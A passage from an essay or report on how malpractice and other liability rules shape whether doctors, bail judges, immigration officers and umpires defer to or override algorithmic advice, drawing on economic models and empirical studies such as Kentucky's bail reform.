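Malpractice law may encourage both defensive overrides and defensive deference. Price and colleagues read the law as making it safest for a doctor to prescribe the usual drug when software recommends an unusual one, which is a defensive override if she thinks the software is right. The mock jurors who judged radiologists harshly for dismissing a correct flag give radiologists a reason to defer defensively to flags. When software advises treatment, the doctor should withhold it only if she is more than 91 percent sure that the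 advice is wrong. If she bears 20 percent of the harm after deferring and all of it after overriding, she will withhold treatment only if she is more than 98 percent sure, and some healthy people will get treatment they don't need.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) derives thresholds of the same form, but adds a penalty for errors made against the software's recommendation instead of dividing up the harm. In the example above, an extra penalty of 4 for needless treatment makes the threshold (1 + 4)/(11 + 4), or 1/3 again.

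Some of this penalty can come from institutions, since a bad outcome after an override may lead to an audit or a lawsuit. McLaughlin and Spiess also give a psychological explanation. People tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and an operator may measure gains and losses against the outcome of following the recommendation. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the doctor's threshold rises from 1/11 to 1/6, even when the law treats both mistakes alike. Legislators could correct this by halving her liability for mistaken overrides, but they would need to know how averse to losses doctors are. If they overestimated it, doctors would override defensively instead.

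Paperwork has a similar effect. If the doctor must justify every override in writing, and the effort is equivalent to a loss of 0.5 units, her threshold rises to 1.5/11, or about 14 percent. A hospital could cancel this out by requiring an equally long note whenever she defers, but doctors would then spend a lot of time documenting easy cases.

A large enough penalty can make advice worse than no advice. An operator who can freely ignore a recommendation, and who understands how reliable it is, should do at least as well with it as without it, but one who is afraid to ignore it may do worse. Suppose a doctor working alone would be right for 90 patients in 100, and the software is right for 80. If she never dares to override it, her mistakes double from 10 to 20. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers make the recommendation that operators are afraid to override less often, or have the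 software return "don't know" in borderline cases, so that the operator has no recommendation to override. This loses some information, so it makes most sense where the software has little to add.

The penalty can also improve decisions when the operator's own priorities are wrong. A judge who cares too little about needless detention may decide better if rejecting a recommendation for release carries a penalty. This was presumably part of the reason for Kentucky's bail recommendations.

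### The decision to check

The doctor's estimate of *p* depends on how hard she looks. Suppose the advice not to treat is wrong in 5 percent of cases. A check, such as reading the scan herself, catches 80 percent of these errors and raises no false alarms. Each error she catches saves 10 units, so checking saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4 units per case. If the time and effort of checking amount to 0.3 units, the check is worth doing. She will check if she bears all the harm, but not if she bears half, because checking then saves her only 0.2 units. She needs to bear at least 75 percent of the harm for the check to be worthwhile to her.

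Reducing liability for both possible mistakes by the same proportion therefore leaves the override threshold unchanged but weakens the doctor's incentive to check. She gets less of the benefit of checking and still bears the whole burden. Without a check, her estimate stays at 5 percent, below the 9 percent threshold, so she follows the software every time even though the threshold is correct.

The next table compares five rules when a check costs 0.3. The last column adds the cost of checking to the harm from the remaining mistakes.

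| Doctor's share after deferring | Doctor's share after overriding | Override threshold | What she does | Total cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 9% | Checks, and overrides the errors she finds | 0.40 |
| 50% | 50% | 9% | Defers without checking | 0.50 |
| 20% | 100% | 33% | Defers without checking | 0.50 |
| 0% | 100% | Never overrides | Defers without checking | 0.50 |
| 100% | 20% | 2% | Overrides without checking | 0.95 |

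The worst result comes from protecting doctors from liability only when they override the advice. Unchecked advice has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, which is above the 2 percent threshold, so the doctor treats everybody. This costs her 0.19 per case, while checking the advice and following it when she finds no error would cost her 0.4. Patients and insurers pay the rest of the cost of the needless treatment.

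The rankings depend on the numbers chosen. A doctor who bears 20 percent of the harm after deferring will still make any check whose burden to her is less than 0.08. A generous excuse is therefore less dangerous where checks are quick, as when a police officer only has to read a number plate.

Doctors also care about their patients, which the table leaves out. Suppose that, whatever the law does, the doctor bears a tenth of the harm from any mistake through guilt and damage to her reputation. Under a full excuse for deference, she now overrides when *p* exceeds about 52 percent, instead of never. She therefore acts on serious doubts she already has, but she still skips the check because it saves her only 0.04.

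### Sharing liability with the developer

So far the software's accuracy has been fixed. In reality the developer decides how much to spend on it, and a court could make the developer pay whatever part of the harm the operator doesn't. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, ask how best to divide the harm between them. Events in their model happen in this order:

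1. The developer chooses the software's accuracy *q*, the probability that its prediction is right, and sets a price.
2. The user decides whether to buy it.
3. The user sees the prediction and chooses an effort *e*, which is the probability of learning whether a risky action would bring any benefit.
4. She takes the action if the prediction is favourable, unless she has learned that it would be useless.
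5. If there is a loss, she pays a share α of it and the developer pays the rest.

For example, the software may predict that a patient has a cancer for which there is a harsh treatment, while the doctor's effort tells her whether this particular patient would benefit from that treatment. Let *c* be the harm from acting on a wrong prediction, and *v* the probability that the action would be beneficial if the prediction were right. After a favourable prediction, the expected loss is

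(1 − *q*) × [1 − (1 − *v*)*e*] × *c*.

The first factor is the chance that the software is wrong. The second is the chance that the doctor goes ahead with treatment, which she does unless her effort reveals that it would be useless. Extra effort therefore reduces the loss at the rate (1 − *q*)(1 − *v*)*c*, and she gains a share α of that reduction.

As an invented example, suppose accuracy is 90 percent, *v* is one half, *c* is 10, and effort costs *e*²/2, so its marginal cost is *e*. The best level of effort is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5. A user who pays for the whole loss chooses 0.5, and one who pays for half chooses 0.25.

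If users judge the software's accuracy correctly, full user liability also leads the developer to invest the right amount in accuracy. Better software reduces a user's expected liability, so she will pay more for it. The developer is a monopolist in this model and can raise its price by the full amount she saves. It therefore keeps improving the software until the next improvement would cost more than the losses it prevents. Sharing liability would only reduce the user's effort and give the developer a reason to hold back on accuracy, because better software makes users less careful and the developer would now pay part of the resulting damages.

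Suppose the user has automation bias and thinks software with 90 percent accuracy is right 95 percent of the time. She sees only half the real risk, so her effort falls from 0.5 to 0.25, as if she paid for only half the loss. If the software's accuracy stays the same, no division of the loss can fully correct this, because her share can't exceed 100 percent. Double damages would restore her effort to 0.5 in this example, but they would be a harsh response to a sincere mistake.

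The developer's investment depends on how much her opinion of the software changes when it improves. Suppose true accuracy rises by one percentage point. If she thinks it has risen by two points, she overpays and the developer invests too much. If she thinks it has risen by half a point, she underpays and the developer invests too little.

When the developer bears part of the loss, the user has less reason to be careful, and she was already taking too little care. But the developer's income also depends less on her misjudgment. If she overpays for improvements, the developer has been spending too much on accuracy. Sharing the loss leads it to spend less, and the less accurate software gives her a reason to be more careful. Sharing is better than full user liability if these gains outweigh the initial drop in her care. If she underpays, the result is uncertain, because a liable developer wants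 fewer errors but also knows that better software will make her less careful.

So automation bias can justify making developers pay a share. Whether it does depends on how users' beliefs respond to changes in accuracy, which a legislator will rarely know and which probably differs between products. The clearest argument for developer liability here also has the developer making its software less accurate, which is a little awkward for supporters of that liability. Obidzinski and Oytana think similar reasoning applies to users who distrust software. Those users make too much effort under full liability, and sharing it might again help.

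### When the operator is an employee

This model doesn't fit nurses or detectives well. Full user liability works in it only because the person who fears being sued also decides what to pay for the software, and employees don't make that decision. If the law makes a nurse liable but the hospital chooses the program, the hospital can save money by buying a cheaper one that makes more errors and leave her liable for them. In theory she could demand higher wages for the risk, but she would need to know the error rate and have some bargaining power.

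The result applies better when the "user" is the hospital. Vicarious liability gives it a reason to pay for accuracy and to give its employees time to check. In the earlier example, a hospital that bears all the harm would spend 0.3 per case on the doctor's time to save 0.4. The hospital still has to make sure she uses that time to check, and it may do so badly, as Uber did when it filmed its test drivers but rarely watched the recordings.

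Obidzinski and Oytana also assume that users can pay whatever they owe. Suppose an error does $5 million of harm and a nurse can lose at most $50,000. Even if she is held fully liable, she bears at most 1 percent of the harm. A check that saves society 0.4 units then saves her only 0.004, so she has almost no reason to do it. The economists Hay and Spier showed in 2005 that when users can't pay in full, it can be better to make the manufacturer cover the shortfall.

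The fixed decision rule is a more basic limitation. The user never acts after an unfavourable prediction, even if she is convinced that it is wrong. After a favourable one, she holds back only if she learns that the action would be useless. Obidzinski and Oytana accept that this rule is not always the best one and adopt it partly to keep the mathematics manageable. But her effort is then not really a check on the software, because it can prevent harm from a wrong prediction only by revealing a separate reason not to act. The model leaves out, for example, a doctor who re-examines the patient and concludes that the diagnosis is wrong. The results are therefore better evidence about who should pay for accuracy than about how to encourage overrides.

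Developer liability can also reduce how many people use a helpful product. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) illustrates this with a system, such as a partly self-driving car, that sometimes hands control to a person. The basic version needs help in 60 percent of situations and the advanced version in 20 percent. A quarter of buyers don't foresee the harm their own inattention could cause, so they put no value on protection from liability. If the developer pays for all harm and sells at a price everyone will accept, it earns more from the advanced version, which is also better for society. But it can earn still more by raising the price and selling only to the other three quarters.

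The example's figures suggest that the developer would earn more by selling those buyers the basic version. Selling them the advanced version earns 2 units, while selling them the basic version at 26 would earn 0.75 × (26 − 12) − 5 = 5.5, where 12 is the expected liability per buyer and 5 is the development cost. Developer liability would then have shrunk the market without improving the product. Different figures could easily reverse this, so the example shows only that liability doesn't automatically produce better software.

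### Accuracy that buyers cannot see

A hospital may be unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) show in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that the effect of full operator liability depends on whether buyers can observe accuracy. If they can't, they won't pay more for it, and a developer that never pays damages has no reason to invest in improving it. Accuracy then stays at the level freely available research has already reached. If buyers can observe accuracy, full operator liability gives the best result, as it does for Obidzinski and Oytana's unbiased users.

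The two models therefore differ mainly in whether buyers can tell how accurate the software is. A hospital that tests a program on its own patients before buying it is closer to the buyer who can, while a small police force that relies on a sales presentation is closer to the one who can't. Making that force's officers liable for errors would do little to improve the software.

The operator in De Chiara and colleagues' model can also make a real check, which is costly but may reveal that the software's output was a hallucination, meaning a plausible answer based on false information. If her action harms someone, she suffers a loss to her reputation that nobody compensates, even when the developer pays the damages.

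In one of their numerical examples, a risky action is worth 4 to the operator. With probability 0.3 conditions are bad, and the action does 20 units of harm to others and she loses 4 in reputation. Checking the advice reduces her payoff by 0.2 and catches 80 percent of hallucinations. If she has to pay for the harm, their formulas imply that she will check favourable advice when the software is right between about 57 and 95 percent of the time. Below that range she avoids the risk, and above it she follows the advice without checking. If the developer has to pay, she always follows favourable advice and never checks it, because even without advice she would accept a 30 percent chance of losing 4 in order to gain 4.

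A stronger concern for reputation doesn't simply correct this. When the developer pays, an operator with a lot of reputation at stake may spend time checking software so unreliable that she should ignore it. In other circumstances, she may refuse to use software that would be worth using with a check, because she knows she won't bother to check it once someone else is paying and she doesn't want to risk her reputation on unchecked advice.

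Good checking by operators can also weaken a developer's incentive to improve its software. If operators catch 80 percent of hallucinations, a liable developer pays on average only a fifth as much per hallucination, so it spends less on preventing them. Some of that cutback is sensible, because there is no point in preventing the same harm twice. But De Chiara and colleagues find that the developer can cut back too far, because it ignores the burden errors place on the operator.

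They conclude that operator liability can be the better rule only when it leads to worthwhile checking. Once software is accurate enough that checking it is not worthwhile, holding the operator liable achieves nothing, while holding the developer liable at least improves the software. The best rule could therefore change as the technology improves. This seems right if the software is equally accurate across cases, but if accuracy varies between groups of patients, a rule based on the average would remove the incentive to check for the groups where it is still needed.

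### An excuse for operators who check

Legislators could excuse only the operators who checked, which is a middle option between full liability and a general excuse. In the earlier example, a doctor who skips the check then faces the full expected harm of 0.5 per case. If she checks, she bears only the 0.3 burden of the check, because she is not liable for errors it misses, which a careful colleague would also have missed. She therefore checks, as she would under full liability. Negligence law already works roughly like this.

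The drawback is that the doctor would make the check at any cost up to 0.5, although it saves only 0.4. Courts can avoid this by following Learned Hand's formula and requiring only checks that save more than they cost. Skipping a check that costs 0.45 would then not be negligent, so the doctor would have no reason to perform it for show.

De Chiara and colleagues analyse a rule of this kind, under which the developer pays if the operator checked and the operator pays if she didn't. It leads to more checking than either simpler rule, and sometimes too much. When the activity is safe enough that she would go ahead anyway, she may check only to shift liability to the developer.

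If a log shows that an operator checked the guidance but not what she found, an operator with little reputation at stake may discover a hallucination and go ahead anyway, because the developer will pay. An excuse should therefore depend on whether she acted reasonably on what she found, and the record should include that finding. De Chiara and colleagues find that full operator liability no longer has an advantage over the alternatives if courts can verify both the check and its result.

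Obidzinski and Oytana assume instead that courts can't observe the user's effort, so they rule out a negligence standard for users. They do consider a minimum standard of accuracy for developers, but doubt that courts could set it correctly or cheaply find out how much a developer had invested. Whether courts can observe a user's effort depends on the job. A detective's phone call to confirm an alibi leaves a record. Software can log how long a radiologist had a scan open, but not whether she was paying attention, so an excuse based on the log would partly reward radiologists for leaving scans open.

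### Avoiding the advice

The operators in these models get into trouble for what they do with advice, and a doctor can sometimes avoid this by not asking for any. *Artificial Intelligence on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) models a doctor who can consult software before choosing between a standard and a nonstandard treatment. The software recommends one of the two. If she cared only about her patients, she would consult it when she was unsure. Suppose the software is right 80 percent of the time, and consulting it makes the patient worse off by 5 percent of the difference between a good and a bad outcome. She would then consult it when she put the chance that the standard treatment was right between 25 and 75 percent.

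Fees and the risk of lawsuits affect which patients a doctor uses advisory software for. In an easy case, she can collect a fee for using the software and then do what she had already planned, because the recommendation is unlikely to differ from her plan. In a harder case, it is more likely to differ. If she then rejects the recommendation and the patient suffers, the patient's lawyer can use it as evidence against her. She may therefore choose not to use the software in harder cases, where its advice would be most valuable.

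A clinician may be more reluctant to consult software that is more accurate. Suppose she has settled on a nonstandard treatment and turns out to be wrong. Software that is right 80 percent of the time would have warned her in 80 percent of such cases, and software that is right 99 percent of the time would have warned her in almost all of them. Greater accuracy therefore makes it more likely that a warning will be on file when she has to defend herself.

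Dai and Singh compare two liability rules, neither of which is better for every patient. Under the first, which they treat as current law, only nonstandard treatment exposes the doctor to liability, as in the Oldrug and Newdrug example. The second makes the software's recommendation the standard of care, so a doctor who consults the software is fully excused if she follows it and liable only if she departs from it. Under this rule, doctors would no longer skip the software and prescribe the standard treatment just to avoid liability. But if liability for defying the software were heavy enough, some doctors would prescribe the nonstandard treatment without consulting it, to avoid receiving a recommendation against that treatment.

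They also find that an insurer does better to pay for the software only when the doctor follows it, because she then has less reason to run it for the fee and ignore the result. This saves money, but the doctor loses the fee whenever she overrides the software, even when she is right to do so.

Many operators can't avoid seeing the advice. A risk score may appear automatically when a nurse opens a patient's record, and a judge may receive one with the case file. The deployer then chooses whether the advice is shown, and the operator decides only whether to check it and whether to override it.

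Where operators can choose not to use software, their reluctance may push the developer to improve it. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability*, model software that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients. Based on an American anti-discrimination rule, they assume that a doctor is liable if she follows a wrong recommendation for a patient in that group. As her liability rises from a low level, she consults the software for fewer of these patients, so a rule meant to protect them at first reduces their access to it. But the developer earns a fee each time she uses the software, so when her liability is high enough, it is profitable for the developer to improve accuracy for the disadvantaged group or make accuracy equal for everyone, and her use recovers.

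Simply requiring equal accuracy can leave both groups worse off. Improvements for the disadvantaged group cost more, so the developer may comply mainly by letting accuracy fall for the other group. Higher liability can eventually lead to better software, but only if the doctor knows how accurate the software is for each group. Otherwise, the developer would gain little by improving it, and disadvantaged patients could lose access without getting anything in return.

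## What operators do when guidance shields or exposes them

The economists' models predict that operators will follow software more often when following it protects them. This is hard to test on real operators because a new program usually changes both what they know and what others can blame them for. Kentucky's 2011 bail reform is a rare exception because it gave judges recommendations based on risk levels they already had available.

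### Kentucky's bail judges

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a court officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could also say whether a checklist put the risk of missing court or being rearrested at low, moderate or high. The checklist awarded up to 24 points, mostly for criminal history, but judges heard only the level. They then decided on bail within a few minutes.

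From 8 June 2011, officers had to report the risk level, and the legislature recommended against money bail for everyone below the high-risk cutoff of 14 points. Albright calls release without money bail "lenient bail". Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk". The checklist stayed the same. A cutoff of 4 points would have matched the judges' existing habits, so by choosing 14 the legislature asked them to grant lenient bail much more often.

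Albright models the judge's choice as a comparison of two expected burdens. A defendant released without money bail has a probability *m* of missing court or being rearrested, in which case the judge suffers blame *B*. Money bail keeps the defendant in jail with probability *d*, in which case the judge bears a burden *D*. The judge sets money bail when *mB* > *dD*. With invented values of 10 percent for *m*, 10 for *B*, 50 percent for *d* and 1 for *D*, the judge compares 1 with 0.5 and sets money bail.

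If a recommendation only gives judges the defendant's risk level, the Kentucky law should have changed nothing, because judges could already get it. But if the legislature takes some of the blame for releases it recommended, *B* falls. At a *B* of 4, the judge compares 0.4 with 0.5 and releases the same defendant.

In one research design, Albright compares the change in lenient bail among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, who got the recommendation, with the change among high-risk defendants. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points more in the first group, an increase of about 50 percent over its starting rate of 31 percent. This estimate covers all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, not just those near the cutoff. Albright left out offences for which the same law directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, since that could have changed the mix of defendants.

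The other design compares defendants just below the cutoff of 14 with those at it. After the law took effect, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common among those just below. Some of that gap had other causes, because defendants below the cutoff were also labeled "moderate" instead of "high" and fewer of them had felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40 percent over the 16 percent rate among defendants who scored 14.

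Even that estimate may be slightly too high. Officers did not have to mention the risk level before the law, so some judges may have started hearing the level and the recommendation together. To estimate how many, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Falling on the low side raised lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 percent reduces the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or a rise of 30 to 40 percent.

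Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the label added no new information. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 points.

| Defendants | Baseline rate of lenient bail | Rise (percentage points) | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low-risk and moderate-risk | 31% | 15 | About 50% |
| At the cutoff, after adjustment | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 | 30–40% |
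| Misdemeanour, no risk factors | 66% | About 15 | 22% |

The data cover less than three months before the law, so the estimates at the cutoff are fairly noisy. But the designs have different weaknesses and lead to the same conclusion, that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk.

### Blame, effort or obedience

Albright thinks the recommendations worked by letting judges share the blame. Some anecdotes support this. Judges in New York have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

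The statistics can't distinguish this explanation from others in which lenient bail also becomes more attractive. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it was the default. Giving a two-word reason takes little effort, but even a little extra effort can affect decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work. The statistics would also fit McLaughlin and Spiess's idea that people dislike losses measured against a recommended choice.

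Judges may also have been doing what the legislature wanted. A statute that recommends release is an official statement that the state has been jailing too many people, and a judge might follow it out of respect for the law without thinking about press coverage. If so, the Kentucky results show that judges respond to policy but provide little evidence about excuses. Albright describes the mechanism more cautiously in the abstract of a later version, as recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which could cover all of these explanations.

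The pattern across risk scores doesn't show whether fear of blame alone explains the recommendation's effect. Lenient bail rose by 14.8 points for defendants with a score of 0 and by 10.1 points for those with a score of 13. The model doesn't strictly predict a larger rise for the riskiest defendants, even though their release is most likely to go wrong, because the effect also depends on how many judges were close to changing their minds.

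Judges remained free to depart from the recommendation, and they still required money bail in roughly half of the cases in which the law advised against it. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), full compliance would have raised the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only four, from 63 to 67 percent. Release rates probably changed less than bail decisions because some defendants would have paid bail and been released anyway.

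American judges are immune from damages, so the pressure on them is reputational. Albright's model assumes this explicitly, and "liability" in the paper means exposure to criticism, so the findings apply only indirectly to malpractice. A doctor who follows software may escape a lawsuit as well as criticism, which should strengthen the effect, but insurance usually pays the damages, which should weaken it. We can't estimate from the Kentucky figures how large the effect of a legal excuse would be.

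A more direct test would change how much scrutiny judges face without changing the algorithm, and elections come close to this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges in competitive partisan races became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. The number of defendants who missed court or were rearrested changed little, so this extra deference did not noticeably improve decisions. However, the recommendation and the judge's political interest both favoured detention, so a judge who simply wanted to look tough would have behaved the same way.

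### Immigration officers and selective judges

Operators with less independence than judges may have more to fear from overriding guidance. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to help officers decide whether to detain migrants. Until 2017 the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor, but ICE then stopped it from recommending release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent.

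Albright points out that ICE changed the tool's risk predictions at the same time, so the missing recommendation can't explain the whole fall. But Hausman also found that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the tool's advice, which gave officers who noticed this a reason to stop ordering it. Supervisors may also have caused part of the fall themselves, without any change in officers' own views. ICE officers lack the "prestige and independence" of judges, as Hausman puts it, and in this respect they are more like nurses and detectives.

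Interviews can show motives that court records leave out. Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts between July 2022 and July 2023 for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*. Several said they feared releasing someone who then hurt somebody. Judges in one county spoke of a local newspaper rule, meaning they didn't want today's decision in tomorrow's paper. One judge, called Hall in the article, said of the risk score that "sometimes we'll use it as a justification" for a release the victim opposes.

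This is fairly direct evidence that judges use scores to shield themselves from blame. But when a score was politically inconvenient, they said they were ruling "despite" it and gave another reason. Esthappan watched one judge detain a man with a low score because his gun had an extended magazine, and the same judge described ignoring high scores that came from old convictions. Judges also told Esthappan that nobody holds them to account for detaining low-risk people, so a harsh override carried little risk for them.

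If operators can cite the software when it supports them and ignore it without consequence when it doesn't, a legal excuse based on following it will mostly protect decisions they had already made. Interviews can't show how often this happens, and judges may not know their own motives. Time pressure also leads judges to rely on the software. Another judge said the score was most useful when he had no time to read the file, which sounds more like automation bias than an attempt to avoid blame.

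Esthappan also cites an earlier evaluation in which Kentucky judges used risk assessments much more at first and then much less, as officials lost enthusiasm for the tool. That fits the policy explanation a little better than the blame explanation, unless judges thought the tool would protect them from blame only while officials defended it.

### Tennis umpires and public reversals

Hawk-Eye, a camera system, puts pressure on professional tennis umpires by exposing their mistakes to the crowd. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call and have Hawk-Eye show on a stadium screen where the ball had landed. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares initial calls in 109 matches without challenges and 589 matches with them. Hawk-Eye had already been recording ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge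 calls, which made it possible to identify mistakes in both periods.

For balls that landed up to 20 mm out, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 percent. But for balls that landed up to 20 mm in, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

Umpires seem to have avoided wrong "out" calls because reversing them is more unpleasant. If the umpires wrongly call a ball "in" during a rally, the correction settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue. Within matches, umpires also became less likely to repeat the kind of mistake a challenge had just exposed, and they adjusted more after a wrong "out" call.

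Players' challenges corrected about 34 percent of mistaken "in" calls but only 22 percent of mistaken "out" calls. The umpires had moved towards mistaken "in" calls even though these were more likely to be publicly corrected, so they seem to have cared less about the number of reversals than about how awkward each one was. Lawmakers who want to predict defensive behaviour should probably consider everything operators go through after a mistake, including the inquiry and the months of waiting, as well as the chance of losing a case.

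The next table shows initial mistakes per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line, and the mistakes that remained after challenges.

| Mistake | Without challenges | With challenges, initial | With challenges, remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called "in" but was out | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Called "out" but was in | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |

Umpires made fewer mistakes overall when calls could be challenged, so there is no clear sign that they relaxed because Hawk-Eye would catch their errors. After adjusting for differences between matches, their initial error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, which could be chance. But the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points for serves landing within 20 mm of the line.

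Whether the change was an improvement depends on the relative harm of the two mistakes. Almog and colleagues calculate that if the mistakes are equally bad and correcting them has no downside, the umpires' response made Hawk-Eye about a third more valuable than if they had carried on as before. If a mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call, the response made it less valuable. The two mistakes are probably about equally bad in tennis, but often not in medicine and policing, where an operator may be less bothered by the more harmful one.

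Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and when Almog and colleagues compared only events observed both with and without challenges, the shift was somewhat smaller and no longer statistically significant. The umpires also made their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's answer, so their calls show how people respond to the threat of correction, but not whether that threat would make them defer to advice.

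Other experiments cited by Almog and colleagues suggest that exposure can make people use software less. In one, people disregarded AI recommendations out of concern for their image, even when others' opinions had no financial consequences for them. In another, workers used AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. The effect of exposure therefore depends largely on who is watching and what they think the operator's role is. Following software may protect an elected judge from voters but embarrass an employee who wants to look skilled.

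### Accountability in flight simulators

Psychologists have tested more directly whether accountability makes people check. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a baseline experiment in which 80 students worked on a simplified flight simulation and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right.

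Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 of the same six for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and nearly a quarter followed it every time. They did so even though they estimated that the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, below its actual rate of 94 percent. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84 for students without it.

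In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tried to reduce these errors by telling students they would have to justify their performance. This worked when the students were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for a narrower part of the job, such as response time, did not bring the same improvement. An employer who judges radiologists by how many scans they read could therefore undo much of what a malpractice rule achieves.

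Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance, but those who already felt accountable for how they handled the automation did better. The researchers found this link only by looking back through the data, and it may not be causal. Conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more.

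Pilots already answer to airlines and regulators, so an experimenter asking them to justify themselves may have added very little accountability. The same could be true of doctors. If so, increasing their already heavy liability would have less effect than the models predict. Removing it could still do harm, though the experiment didn't test that.

### Recent experiments with clinicians

There is strong evidence that wrong advice misleads clinicians. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers. Experience helped a great deal,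 but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, people with more experience relied less on the software, but they may also underuse accurate advice as a result. The suggestions influenced participants even when the system was poor.

Doubt doesn't always lead to an override either. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The study suggests they may have done so because the advice seemed plausible, saved effort or was hard to verify, although defensive deference would look the same. It also cites an experiment in which 223 dermatologists followed correct advice more than incorrect advice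 and mostly trusted their own judgment, so the problem varies by specialty.

These studies didn't change what clinicians stood to lose. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) did raise the stakes, though not for clinicians. Its third study gave some people AI advice and gave some an incentive to be accurate. Access to the advice reduced accuracy by 17 percentage points without the incentive and by 11 points with it, so the incentive recovered a little over a third of the loss. But it had no detectable effect on how much the advice reduced people's willingness to admit that they didn't know. This is a reason to doubt that liability will encourage doctors to ask for a second opinion.

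No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied clinicians' actual legal exposure. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* comes closest. In it, 96 physicians worked through simulated cases under different statements of how responsibility was split between them and the AI. The study was motivated by the concern that sharing responsibility makes clinicians less vigilant, because each assumes that someone else will answer for a mistake. With about 24 physicians in each of four groups, it could detect only large effects. Reading a statement about responsibility in an online exercise is also very different from facing a lawsuit.

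So far, the evidence that liability drives doctors' behaviour is mostly what doctors say. Grayson Baird told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Earlier American experiments with lay jurors, which Tacconelli and colleagues cite as their starting point, suggest that this fear is reasonable, but they did not observe doctors. A good trial would give radiologists real scans and deliberately imperfect software, tell some of them that a documented check protects them in any later hospital review, and count both kinds of override.

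### When overriding makes decisions worse

A rule can easily lead operators to override an algorithm more often without improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw an algorithm's risk score and its recommendation to release or detain. The judges often overrode the recommendation, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

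A judge may override the algorithm because they prefer to release more or fewer people, which is not a prediction error. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 70 of 100 defendants, the comparison is with the 70 whom the algorithm scored as safest. If more of the judge's 70 miss court or commit a new offence, the judge's overrides made the predictions worse.

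Nobody knows how the defendants judges detained would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. Angelova and colleagues used the lenient judges' records to estimate what would have happened if strict judges had released defendants with similar scores.

The researchers found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones, so the judges were probably not reducing one of these outcomes at the expense of the others.

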